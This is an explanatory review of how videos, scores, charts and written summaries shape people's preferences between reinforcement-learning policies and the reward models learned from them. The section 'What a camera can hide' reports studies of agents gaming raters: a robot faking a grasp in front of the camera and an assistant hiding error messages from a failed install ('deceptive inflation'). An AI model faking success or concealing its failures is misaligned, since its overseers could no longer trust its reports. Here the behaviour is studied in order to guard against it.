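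In a highway game with 12 policies, grouping the policies by behaviour and grouping them by results produced very different groups. Agreement was close to 0 in most comparisons, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. For example, three fast policies had similar results, but the videos showed that two of them overtook readily while the third stayed well behind the car in front. Some of the mismatch may come from the method, because two policies that drive alike can seem different if their most important moments happened in different traffic.

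Osika and colleagues suggest showing non-technical decision makers one representative policy from each group. This would make the choice much easier, but the grouping would determine which policies they see. The algorithm found ten alternative groupings of the same 12 policies, which balanced behaviour and results differently, so a manager who saw representatives from one grouping might never see the policy they would have picked from another. The researchers did not test their summaries on people, and they call user studies a critical next step.

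Mone and colleagues use videos more sparingly. Their software compares 50 runs of each policy and flags neighbours on the Pareto front that behave very differently, so people know which pairs to watch. It also scores how well similar results predict similar behaviour, with 1 as the best score. The submarine game, which they designed to hide differences in behaviour, scored about 0.5. The simulated running robot scored 0.99 and the hopping robot about 0.95, so the table of results indicated behaviour well for most neighbouring policies there. The hopping robots that lunged or stayed upright were exceptions, and few people would have found them by watching random pairs from a set of 160 policies.

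Neither method explains how a particular behaviour affects the objectives. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) addresses this by cutting an agent's runs into short segments, grouping similar ones, and training a new policy without one of the groups to see how the results change. For a running robot with equal weights on speed and saving energy, leaving out the segments with small, slow hops raised the speed score by 34% and lowered the energy-saving score by 15%. Leaving out one group with longer strides lowered the speed score by 29% and raised the energy-saving score by 11%.

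Figures like these could accompany a clip to show viewers that the small hops save energy but reduce speed. But the method doesn't always find such a link. When speed had three-quarters of the weight, leaving out any one group changed neither score by more than 5%. Rajapakse and colleagues also did not test whether the explanations help people.

Viewers also can't use fixed summaries to check a suspicion. The 2025 study *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* compared HIGHLIGHTS videos with a tool that let people request particular kinds of clip. Everyone who watched the HIGHLIGHTS videos reported a lack of control over what they saw, and four had trouble confirming or ruling out their guesses about the agent. A manager who suspects that a robot takes shortcuts near schools would want to ask for clips of schools.

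### What a camera can hide

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an algorithm that learns a task from people's choices between pairs of short videos. It fits a reward function to the choices, trains the agent on that function and then shows people new pairs. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour. The clips show only what the camera captures, even when they are well chosen.

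Another robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The raters couldn't tell from a flat image how far away the hand was. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. The lines changed the display but not the raters' goal, so the original error was in judging what the robot had done.

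The case differs from the misreadings in the highway studies because training rewarded the robot for the raters' mistake. Occasional misjudgments of clips add some noise, but if one kind of failure reliably looks like success, an agent trained on the raters' choices will tend to produce more of it.

### Raters who see part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of this problem. They assume that raters value a clip by what they believe happened in it. If $o$ is what the rater sees, $s$ is a full sequence of events that could have produced it, and $G(s)$ is the true total reward of that sequence, the rater's estimate is

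$$\hat{G}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s),$$

where $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability that the rater gives to $s$ after seeing $o$. The rater then chooses between two clips according to the usual logistic formula:

$$P(o_1 \text{ over } o_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\beta\left[\hat{G}(o_1) - \hat{G}(o_2)\right]\right)$$

A larger $\beta$ means less noise. A standard learner is designed as if raters see everything, so it treats $\hat{G}$ as if it were $G$. When a given sequence of events always looks the same to the rater, the agent learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks.

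Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. One policy tries to grasp the object, succeeding 60% of the time and visibly failing otherwise. Another always holds the hand in front of the object. A rater who sees an apparent grasp believes there is a 90% chance that it is real.

| Policy | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 0.60 | 0.54 |
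| Hand in front of the object | 0 | 0.90 |

Training would favour the fake grasp. Making raters more suspicious would not change this. If they believed that only 10% of apparent grasps were real, the values would fall to 0.06 and 0.10, and the fake would still score higher because it looks exactly like a real grasp and appears to succeed more often. Raters need a display that distinguishes real grasps from fake ones, such as the one with white lines.

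A rater's suspicion can help when a hidden failure looks different from a success. In one example from Lang and colleagues, a software assistant can hide the error messages from a failed installation. The rater then sees a log that doesn't mention the program, as if the assistant had never tried to install it. A trusting rater prefers this log to one with an error message, so the assistant learns to hide errors. If the rater thinks such a log is likely enough to conceal a failure, hiding errors no longer improves the assistant's rating.

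Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better than the one raters would really want because it makes them overestimate it more. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which an agent sacrifices real value to stop raters from underestimating it. For instance, an assistant might produce a long, unwanted log so that the user doesn't assume it skipped the work. They prove that if training on these choices selects a suboptimal policy over a truly optimal one, the selected policy must show at least one of these problems relative to the optimal one. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

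An obvious remedy is to tell the learner what raters can see and what they believe. This works only partly. In the grasping example, the raters' choices reveal that an apparent grasp is worth 0.9 to them, so the learner knows that

$$0.9\, G(\text{real}) + 0.1\, G(\text{fake}) = 0.9.$$

A real grasp worth 1 and a fake worth 0 fit this equation, but so do a real grasp worth 0 and a fake worth 9. If real and fake grasps always look identical, collecting more choices between clips will never determine which pair of values is right. Lang and colleagues show that in some other problems the choices determine the values, and that small errors about what raters believe then cause only small errors in the result. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to learners whose own model of the hidden events is inexact.

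Lang and colleagues also ran a small test with simulated raters in the software examples. The standard learner found the best policy in none of the four cases. A learner that accounted for the raters' limited view found it in three, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

The same reasoning applies when people choose between finished policies. Suppose policy A's extra near-collisions all happen behind the robot, where the camera doesn't point, so viewers believe A and B are equally safe. They see only that A is 4 minutes faster, and about 98% of them choose A. A learner that uses the true figures will estimate that people place no weight on near-collisions, however much they care about them.

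Raters may be able to avoid this mistake without a better camera. Lang and colleagues note that someone who knew exactly which policy produced a clip, and reasoned perfectly about the policy's consequences, would judge the clip correctly on average without seeing it. Real people can't do that, but seeing a policy's average results would give them some of the same information.

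## Return and regret figures shown beside a trajectory

Engineers can also print figures beside a clip. These may supply information that the clip doesn't show, but they may also change the standard by which people judge it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with two figures, the partial return and the regret, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an agent on people's judgments.) The two figures can favour opposite clips even when everyone agrees about what is worth having.

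### Two ways to score a segment

Partial return counts only the rewards collected within a segment, while regret also depends on where the segment starts and ends. When actions have predictable results, regret is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{return}(\sigma) + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent could still collect from situation $s$. The bracket is the best total still possible after the segment, so regret is the amount the agent has thrown away.

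Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin it picks up and gains 50 for reaching its goal, which ends the run. The goal is 4 moves away, so the van can earn at most 46. In segment L, it makes 3 moves away from the goal and picks up 2 coins. In segment R, it makes 3 moves towards the goal and picks up nothing.

| | Segment L | Segment R |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
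| Moves left to the goal | 7 | 1 |
| Most it can still earn | 43 | 49 |
| Best possible total | 42 | 46 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

Each preference model puts the difference between the segments through the logistic function. With partial return, the chance that someone prefers L is

$$P(L) = \text{logistic}(-1 - (-3)) = 88\%,$$

and with regret it is

$$P(L) = \text{logistic}(0 - 4) = 2\%.$$

A learner that assumes the wrong model can therefore get people's tradeoffs badly wrong. Suppose it knows the cost of a move and the value of the goal, and wants to find out how many moves a coin is worth to people. If a coin is worth $c$, L leads R by $2c$ in the partial-return model and by $2c - 6$ in the regret model. In this example, everyone really values a coin at one move:

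| How people judge | Share choosing L | Value of a coin, partial-return learner | Value of a coin, regret learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | 88% | 1 move | 4 moves |
| By regret | 2% | −2 moves | 1 move |

One mismatch makes people seem willing to drive out of their way to avoid coins, and the other makes them seem to value coins four times as much as they do.

A related problem arises when the learner can give each action its own reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a learner that interprets regret-based answers as partial return. The "reward" it learns is how far each action falls short of the best one. For the van, that would be 0 for a move towards the goal, −1 for a move away that picks up a coin and −2 for a move away that doesn't. An agent can still use these numbers to choose good actions, but they don't show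 how people weigh moves against coins.

### Which figure people follow unprompted

Most research on learning from human preferences assumes partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed the regret model partly because partial return ignores what is about to happen. In one of its examples, one clip ends as a car speeds towards a brick wall, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the car hasn't hit anything yet. If raters of the delivery robot chose clips like the second one, a learning algorithm that assumes partial return could infer that they prefer near-collisions.

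Knox and colleagues compared the models using 1,812 choices by 50 people about a van game. The game was like the one above, with added hazards such as a sheep that ended the run with a 50-point penalty. They first taught people the rewards, expressed as dollars, and let them drive the van. The regret model predicted people's choices better. It typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, compared with 54% for the partial return model and 50% for guessing.

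The regret model's advantage is modest, but the best route in the game was hard to work out, which should have put the regret model at a disadvantage. When the difference in partial return was the same, people still tended to choose the segment that left the van better placed. Reward functions learned with the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often when there were few choices to learn from, though both models did well with many.

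The regret model has theoretical advantages too. Suppose engineers add 2 points to the reward for every step. The returns of L and R both rise by 6, so L's lead and the answers predicted by the partial-return model stay the same. But the van now gains a point for each move, so its best plan is to drive around forever. A partial-return learner can't work out which version of the reward is right from comparisons between segments of equal length. It needs some pairs in which one segment reaches the end of the run early. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based answers always identify a reward function with the right optimal behaviour.

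Return and regret also differ when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a gamble wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 0. The gamble is the better decision because it gains half a point on average, but it would be the worse one if the prize were 9. A rater who judges only by outcomes and never makes a mistake ranks winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing, whether the prize is 11 or 9. The learner therefore can't tell from these answers which action is better. Under the regret model, the rater judges the decision to gamble, whatever its result.

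If actions have predictable results, partial return and regret agree when both clips start in the same place and run to the end, since nothing is left to happen after either one. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), simulated raters compare whole trajectories, although this makes it harder for the learner to work out which part of a run led to the preference. Somebody choosing between finished policies doesn't need that detail, so complete trips are probably safer to show than short segments.

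### Showing one of the figures

Knox and colleagues suspected that people could judge by either outcomes or the quality of decisions, and that the interface might influence which they used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this idea in a display experiment with the same van game.

Participants learned the rewards, drove the van and then compared 35 to 50 pairs of segments. One group of 39 people saw each segment's partial return, labelled "score". Another group of 43 saw each segment's regret, labelled "opportunity cost", along with the two totals used to calculate it. A control group of 42 saw only the segments. All three groups answered "Which shows better behavior?", and the researchers did not tell anyone to use the figures.

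In the control group, 48.6% of answers matched partial return and 55.9% matched regret. People could also call two segments equal, so guessing would not necessarily give 50%. Among people who saw the partial return, 75.3% of answers matched it, and among people who saw the regret, 75.8% matched that. Both improvements were significant (p < 0.01) when measured by how well the full preference models fitted the answers.

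The researchers also learned reward functions from the answers and trained agents on them. They counted an agent as near-optimal if it got at least 90% of the way from random driving to the best possible result. When the learner assumed partial return, answers from the group that saw partial return produced near-optimal agents more often than the control group's answers did, except on the largest dataset, where the two groups tied. The results for regret were similar.

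The researchers had taught everyone the same rewards, so the value of a coin or a move stayed fixed while people's answers shifted. In the studies of tables and charts, researchers had to infer people's priorities from choices or self-reports, so they could not establish that those priorities stayed fixed.

The figures probably did more than help people understand the rewards. The control group had seen all the same figures while learning to drive, and the researchers excluded people who did poorly on a comprehension test. Better understanding should also have made the answers fit both models better. Instead, the answers of people who saw the partial return fitted the partial-return model best, and the answers of people who saw the regret fitted the regret model best.

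The regret figure probably also improved accuracy, since few people can work out the best route at a glance. That explanation is less convincing for partial return, because three moves and two coins are easy to add up. The score seems to have changed the standard people used, and a learner that always uses the same preference model would record this as a change in the stated tradeoff.

The groups did not judge the same mix of pairs, which weakens the experiment. The researchers collected a second round of answers about pairs in which one segment ended the run early, and many of these choices were probably easy. Such pairs made up 46% of the answers in the partial-return group and 41% in the regret group, but only 21% in the control group. This difference can't explain the whole effect, because even if every second-round answer had matched the figure, the different mix would have raised the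 match rate only to about 65% for partial return and 67% for regret. The researchers also lost their records of the people they excluded, so nobody can check whether exclusions differed between the groups.

### Training raters and rewording the question

Engineers usually can't display return and regret figures, because calculating them requires the reward function they are trying to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tested two methods that don't require the reward function when people make their choices.

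The first was training, in which ten people learned to calculate a segment's "score so far" (its partial return). Ten others learned to calculate its "biggest possible final score", which ranks segments in the same order as regret when the segments start in the same place. Both groups practised with feedback, and the researchers told them which considerations to ignore. They then answered a question that matched their training, such as "which path has the highest score so far?" Ten untrained people answered "Which path do you prefer?" In a follow-up, new groups had the same training but then judged a spaceship game with different rewards.

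The second method changed only the question, with nine people per group. The researchers asked one group which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage them to judge by partial return, and asked another which path reflected "better decision-making" to encourage them to judge by regret.

A final experiment, with ten people per group, added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. Luck now mattered, so the researchers also used a third measure, the change in expected return. It equals negative regret when results are predictable, but it also increases with good luck. Someone who wins the lottery has a large positive change in expected return even if buying the ticket was a bad decision. For this measure, the researchers asked people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

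| Method | Intended standard | Matching answers, control | Matching answers, intervention | Better fit to the intended model | Near-optimal agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes (p < 0.01) | Less often |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes (p < 0.01) | More often |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes (p < 0.01) | More often |
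| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | No | More often |
| Question only | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes (p < 0.05) | More often |
| Question only | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Not significant | More often |
| Question only, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Not significant | More often |
| Question only, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Not significant | Mixed |

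Training people to use partial return worked as intended, but it produced worse agents. The likely cause is the problem with equal-length segments, since only 72 of the 500 pairs in this experiment included a segment that ended early. Adding 50 artificial answers about such pairs improved the partial-return learner's results with every group's data. So making raters follow the assumed model more closely doesn't help much if the pairs lack the information the learner needs.

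Training in regret did not carry over to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a second set of rules. People trained in regret reported more difficulty focusing than those trained in partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and rated themselves worse at the calculation. Training also had less room to improve answers, because 72.9% of the untrained group's already matched regret. In the games without tunnels, every control group's answers matched regret more often than partial return.

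Changing only the question had smaller effects. With tunnels, asking which path people would prefer to start with made their answers fit the regret model significantly better, although the researchers had written that question to encourage a different standard. The question about better decision-making did not significantly improve the fit to regret in either game. People's reactions to a question are evidently hard to predict from its wording, but one surprising result among so many comparisons could also be chance.

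All of these results come from very few people. The statistical tests treated each answer as independent, although each person gave about 50. If answers from the same person had a correlation of only 0.1, 500 answers from ten people would carry only as much information as about 85 independent ones. The first training experiment also excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The large shifts towards partial return after training are probably real, but the differences of a few points could easily be noise.

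### Measuring preferences or giving instructions

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend deliberately steering raters. Engineers usually try to make the preference model fit people better, but some gap will remain because people differ and their choices are hard to model. Steering narrows the gap by bringing people's choices closer to the model. Even a model that described those choices perfectly might be hard to learn from, so engineers might still want people to answer in a way that suits the algorithm. Every interface also influences answers to some extent, even if it wasn't designed to.

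They also suggest collecting answers under more than one standard. In a lottery, judgments based on partial return would show that winning is better than losing, while judgments based on regret would show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learner given both kinds of judgment, each labeled with its standard, would have more information than either kind provides alone.

An obvious objection to steering is that if engineers teach people how to score paths and then ask which path scores higher, the answers mostly show whether people can calculate the score, rather than which path they prefer. In the first training experiment, people rated their agreement with the rule they had learned at an average of 4.2 out of 7 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. Yet about three-quarters of answers matched the rule in both groups, so some people trained in partial return were probably giving answers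 they didn't agree with.

This objection is weaker when raters use their own values. A person who has learned to judge by the score so far can still decide how many moves a coin is worth. The instruction then only defines what the answer means, much as a survey might ask for income before tax. But these experiments supplied the values as well as the rule, so they can't show whether steering would change people's own priorities.

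The objection is much stronger when the display includes a regret figure, because engineers need a weight to calculate one. At the busy crossing in the reward-bar example, the detour adds 4 minutes but cuts the chance of a near-collision by 1.5 percentage points. An engineer who assumes avoiding one near-collision per 100 trips is worth 2.4 minutes would show a regret of 0 for going straight and 0.4 for the detour. An engineer who assumes 9.6 minutes would show 10.4 for going straight and 0 for the detour.

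If raters followed the first engineer's figures, with the usual amount of noise, about 60% would choose to go straight. The learner would then estimate a weight of 2.40, the same weight the engineer assumed. The raters might care far more about safety, but the learner couldn't detect this from the data. Showing separate figures for time and near-collisions avoids this problem, because those figures are correct however a person weighs the two.

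Engineers can also direct people's attention to an objective without scoring it. The user study in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) used a simulated robot that had to keep a mug upright, stay close to a table and keep away from a laptop and a person. In some conditions, participants first read an explanation that named the objective the learner most needed guidance on. As in the van game, the researchers had told everyone the robot's objectives, so a reminder could help people apply them. In a study meant to measure how much people care about the laptop, the same reminder might make them care more.

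### Raters who overrule the score

People don't always follow a score they can see. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to compare animations of a simulated robot arm opening a window. The total reward for each segment appeared above it, and the volunteers could use it when a pair was hard to judge. In comparisons like the one illustrated in the paper, most volunteers still preferred the segment with the lower score. The researchers' explanation is that a segment can score well and still look clumsy or indirect.

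The reward function depends on how far the window is open and how close the gripper is to the handle, and it gives no credit for smooth movement. It gives a higher score to an arm holding an open window than to one still opening it. Some of the volunteers may therefore have been judging by something closer to regret, since only the second arm is making progress.

The van's score, by contrast, included everything the researchers had taught participants to value, so they had less reason to overrule it. The volunteers had only a task description and a short practice round, and they could see qualities in the animations that the score they were shown left out. This suggests that a score has less influence when people can see that it is incomplete.

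But the study is weak evidence about the effect of displaying a score. Every volunteer saw the scores, and Cao and colleagues do not report how often the volunteers chose the lower-scoring segments. Without the scores, the volunteers might have done so even more often.

### Charts and keyframes beside robot videos

A display can also show several separate facts about a run and let people weigh them. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of this kind for comparing videos of a robot arm moving cans between tables. Buttons under the videos jump to keyframes, such as a collision or the moment the arm releases the can. Small charts show how unusual each run is on a feature such as speed or power use.

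In the main experiment, 21 people used FARPLS and 21 saw only the two videos and a progress bar. Everyone compared 105 pairs, plus ten repeated pairs that tested consistency. People gave the same answer to a repeated pair 89% of the time with FARPLS and 79% without it (p = 0.005). The FARPLS group also took longer, about 31 minutes compared with 22.5. The two groups did not differ significantly in how mentally demanding they found the task or how confident they were in their answers.

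All 21 people who saw only the videos took collisions into account, but 18 overlooked power use, 14 overlooked the force of contact and 8 overlooked the angle between the gripper and the can. Power use and contact force aren't visible in a video, and people in an earlier round of interviews had said they would consider both if they had the information. Overlooking them therefore reflects the display's effect on accuracy, not a lack of concern.

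It is less clear what made people more consistent. FARPLS started with pairs that differed clearly, which may have helped people settle on their criteria. After each repeated pair, it also displayed a message that praised their care or suggested a break. The group that saw only videos had neither feature, so the charts and keyframes may have contributed little.

The charts could also influence which features people weigh most heavily. FARPLS charts the feature on which a run is furthest from average, in standard deviations. Suppose the delivery robot's trips average 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and use 9% of the battery with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. For a trip that took 13 minutes and used 9.2%, the system would chart battery use, at 2 standard deviations above average, instead of time, at only 1.5. Hardly anyone would care about 0.2 points of battery, but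 many customers would notice a three-minute delay.

Lyu and colleagues did not train a reward model on the answers, so their study doesn't show whether the charts would change the weights a learner estimates. Some participants wanted to see the full list of features and choose which ones to display. Letting them choose would stop the system from emphasising trivial differences, but the researchers point out that people may not know at first which features matter to them.

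## Written summaries against video

A few sentences can describe how a robot behaves over thousands of trips, which no short video can do. But readers depend on the writer to decide what matters, and when there are dozens of policies to describe, the writer may be a language model. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) introduced a method for writing policy summaries automatically and compared the summaries with videos. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a more complicated survival game.

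### From 50 runs to one summary

Most of the tests used small grid worlds. In the one used for the video comparison, an agent has 70 steps to pick up a key and unlock a door. SySLLM first records 50 runs. A captioning program then describes each observation and action in words, for example that the agent is facing a locked door with a key to its left. The language model GPT-4 Turbo writes ten drafts from a prompt containing the captions, the rewards, a description of the game and instructions for the summary.

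To pick one, SySLLM uses a second model to convert each draft $T_i$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(T_i)$, so that drafts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then calculates the average list and each draft's distance from it:

$$c = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \phi(T_i), \qquad d_i = \lVert \phi(T_i) - c \rVert$$

SySLLM keeps the draft with the fifth-smallest distance from the average. According to Admoni and colleagues, drafts close to the average tend to contain general statements, while those further away include more specific details, so a draft in the middle is a compromise.

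This step doesn't check the drafts against the recordings. Suppose nine of ten drafts about the delivery robot's policy A describe its speed, and only one mentions its near-collisions. That draft would probably be the furthest from the average, so SySLLM would discard it, even though it contains the fact a cautious manager most needs. A mistake in most of the drafts would probably survive.

A summary can also describe the recordings accurately and still be wrong about the policy. Policy A has 2 near-collisions per 100 trips, so if they fall at random on separate trips, there is about a 36% chance that 50 recorded trips contain none. For policy B, which has 0.5 per 100 trips, the chance is about 78%. If neither set of recordings contains a near-collision, a careful writer might report that both robots consistently avoid pedestrians. In the survival game, one summary described an agent's episodes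 as having low variance, although the language model had seen only five of them.

### Agreement with experts

To check the language model's summaries, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students who trained reinforcement learning agents. The students watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own summaries, following much the same instructions as the model. The researchers split every summary into separate claims and scored a full match between two claims as 1 and a partial match as 0.5.

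Across eight agents, the machine-written summaries covered 84% of the experts' points on average. The experts reviewed the claims that only the machine had made, and after this review the average correctness score was also 84%.

A score of 84% is good agreement, but in a summary with 12 claims it means that the experts did not support about two claims' worth of content. Some of those claims may have been true, since the language model had 50 runs in the grid worlds and the experts had two minutes of video. Others were probably invented. For example, one summary stated that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", and every expert who reviewed that claim rejected it.

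The score also depended on which expert the summary was compared with. For the agent that unlocked doors most efficiently, the summary covered 92% of one expert's points and 50% of another's. Experts can watch the same video and disagree about what to mention, so a single reference summary would be a poor test of completeness.

### Preferring a summary and recognising an agent

The user study compared SySLLM's text with videos made by HIGHLIGHTS, which picks out the moments when an agent's choice of action matters most. Admoni and colleagues recruited 200 people online and kept 192. The study used three agents from the door game:

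| Agent | What it could see | Doors unlocked | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 7 × 7 squares | 93% | 20 |
| Short-sighted | 3 × 3 squares | 77% | 44 |
| Random | Not relevant | 0% | 70 |

Participants first watched two minutes of either the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent. They then rated both kinds of summary for that agent on clarity, completeness and six other qualities, each on a seven-point scale. The text scored higher on all eight, and the overall difference was significant (p < 10⁻³³). When asked to choose, 75.5% preferred the text. The average preference rating was 5.97 out of 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the text.

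The study's set-up probably favored the written summaries. One question asked whether the summary gave insights that weren't apparent from the video participants had just watched, and more clips of the same agent could hardly add much. Some participants liked that the text explained why the agent behaved as it did. But the language model had only a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, not the calculations behind its choices, so any reasons the model gave were guesses.

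In the second task, each participant saw only one kind of summary. For each of the three agents, they had to match the summary to one of three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than guessing. They did not differ significantly for any agent (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39), and neither group did better for all three.

These null results don't show that the formats are equally informative. If 75% of people recognised an agent with one format and 65% with the other, a study with about 96 people per format would detect the difference only about a third of the time. The task also favoured video, because people who had seen clips could match one video to another, while readers had to imagine what the described behaviour would look like. It is therefore a fairly good result for text that readers did about as well.

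Readers of the text were significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent (p < 0.001) but not significantly more accurate. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found the opposite when it compared two ways of summarising how a team of agents works together. The new method helped 20 participants answer questions about the team's coordination, but they showed only a limited preference for it, perhaps because the older one looked like a familiar flowchart.

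Admoni and colleagues measured which format people liked and whether they could recognise an agent, but not which tradeoffs people stated. Participants did not have to say which agent they would want. The door game would have been unsuitable for that question because its only goal is to open the door quickly, which makes the goal-directed agent better than the other two.

### Two true descriptions of one robot

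With conflicting objectives, a writer can influence the choice without writing anything false. Both of these descriptions of policy B are accurate:

> The robot comes close to hitting someone once in every 200 trips. Its trips take somewhat longer than those of the fastest robot.

> The robot takes 14 minutes per trip, compared with 10 for the fastest robot. It seldom comes close to hitting anyone.

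The first description begins with safety and gives a number for it, while the second does the same for time. If the engineers describe policy A in the same two styles, readers of the first version will know that A has four times as many near-collisions but have to guess how much time it saves. Readers of the second will know the time saved but not the difference in safety.

Suppose all the readers would accept 2.40 extra minutes per trip to have one fewer near-collision per 100 trips. Readers of the first version guess that "somewhat longer" means 2 minutes when the true figure is 4, so only 17% choose A. Readers of the second version guess that the difference in near-collisions is 0.75 per 100 trips when it is actually 1.5, so 90% choose A. A learner that uses the true figures will estimate a weight of 3.73 minutes from the first group's choices and 1.20 minutes from the second's. The descriptions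 changed only how accurately people read the policies, but the first estimate is about three times the second.

Numbers may also influence choices when people have roughly the same information about both attributes. In *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024), 1,000 people were asked to choose between an expensive hotel with a high rating and a cheaper one with a lower rating. One group saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. Both groups knew the possible range of ratings and prices.

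People chose the better-rated hotel 51.6% of the time when the ratings were shown as numbers and 33.0% of the time when the prices were shown as numbers. If people chose the safer policy B at those rates, the learner would estimate 2.71 minutes per near-collision from the first rate and 2.19 from the second.

Noise alone could explain this result, because 51.6% is close to what random answers would produce. Noise is a much less likely explanation for the whole project, which found the same pattern in 20 preregistered experiments, including some that used verbal estimates instead of pictures and some that involved real money. In an experiment about promoting an employee, people who saw one attribute in words and the other in numbers had different preferences from those who saw both in words or both in numbers, so the difference in format between attributes seems to matter.

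Chang and colleagues think numbers have more influence because they are easier to compare. The effect was weaker when the numbers were harder to process. In a related choice between restaurants, people were about equally likely to call cost the more important attribute whether they saw cost as a number (72.4%) or travel time as a number (76.4%). This resembles the result Sun and colleagues got by stretching the axes of a chart.

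These experiments concern numbers, so they don't show that mentioning safety first would have its own effect. Engineers could test this by swapping the order of the two sentences without changing their wording.

### Invented details and a fixed template

An invented detail can be more harmful than an uneven description because the reader has no reason to doubt it. If a summary of policy A included an invented claim that the robot frequently checks for pedestrians, a manager might consider A safer than its record suggests. Current language models are far better than GPT-4 Turbo and would probably invent fewer details. But even a better model couldn't include what the captioner left out, and would still have to choose what to emphasise.

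Written summaries are particularly at risk of leaving things out when there are many objectives. The experts' instructions, which closely followed the language model's prompt, asked for about five key insights. Such a summary of one of Amsterdam's traffic settings could easily omit several of the 11 objectives, and different summaries might omit different ones.

A fixed template would prevent this by giving every objective one sentence, with the same units for every policy. For policy B, the text might read:

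> Trips take 14 minutes on average (the available robots range from 10 to 16). There are 0.5 near-collisions per 100 trips (range 0.25 to 2). Each trip uses 7% of the battery (range 5% to 9%).

Ordinary software can fill in these figures from the simulation results without the risk of fabrication by a language model. Engineers could also randomise the sentence order for each reader, so that they could measure any effect of order and it would tend to average out. The ranges help people judge whether a figure is high or low, but like the rescaled axes of a chart, they depend on which other policies are available.

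The template's main disadvantage is that, like a table, it leaves out behaviour the engineers didn't think to measure. Admoni and colleagues call early template-based explanations brittle. One compromise is to use the template for the objectives and add a short free-form description, the same length for every policy.

Some qualities are hard to express as a number. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* gives the example of a patient with terminal cancer weighing life expectancy against quality of life. Drawing on Chang and colleagues, it recommends stressing the magnitude of whatever has no number. This could correct the bias toward numbers, but the writer has to decide how strongly to stress it, and too much emphasis would create the opposite bias.

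To address invented behaviour in the summaries, Admoni and colleagues suggest pairing each pattern in the text with a clip from the recordings. A reader could then see whether the robot ever did what the text describes. One clip wouldn't show how often the robot did it, so a reader couldn't use it to check a word like "frequently".

### Choosing care after a description or a video

The closest evidence on whether video changes people's choices comes from medicine. In *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia*, Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2009) asked 200 people aged 65 or over what care they would want if they developed advanced dementia. Choosing comfort care means trading a possibly longer life for fewer burdens from treatment.

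An interviewer read all the participants a description of advanced dementia, in which patients can't communicate understandably, walk without help or feed themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 94 of the participants to watch a two-minute video as well. It showed a patient who didn't respond when people tried to talk to her, who travelled in a wheelchair and who needed someone to feed her.

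| Preferred care | Description only | Description and video |
|---|---|---|
| Life-prolonging, including resuscitation and intensive care | 14% | 4% |
| Limited, including hospital and antibiotics but not resuscitation | 19% | 9% |
| Comfort only | 64% | 86% |
| Uncertain | 3% | 1% |

The share choosing comfort care was 22 percentage points higher with the video (95% confidence interval 11 to 34). This is a large effect, and both groups chose from the same options in the same way.

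It is less clear whether the video changed people's priorities or their understanding. On a five-question test about dementia, the video group's average score rose by 2.4 points and the other group's by 1.5. Because the video repeated the narration, its viewers heard the description twice, which could explain some of their gain in knowledge. Reading the description twice to everyone would have made the comparison fairer.

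Volandes and colleagues argue that video helps people imagine a condition that is hard to picture from words. One objection is that video adds emotion as well as information. A patient who doesn't respond to the people around her is upsetting to watch, and a film of the same patient on a better day might have led to different choices. The researchers acknowledge that videos can favour a particular perspective, and they used only one video, which showed a white woman. The lead researcher filmed and edited it, was one of the two interviewers, and made all the follow-up calls knowing who had seen it.

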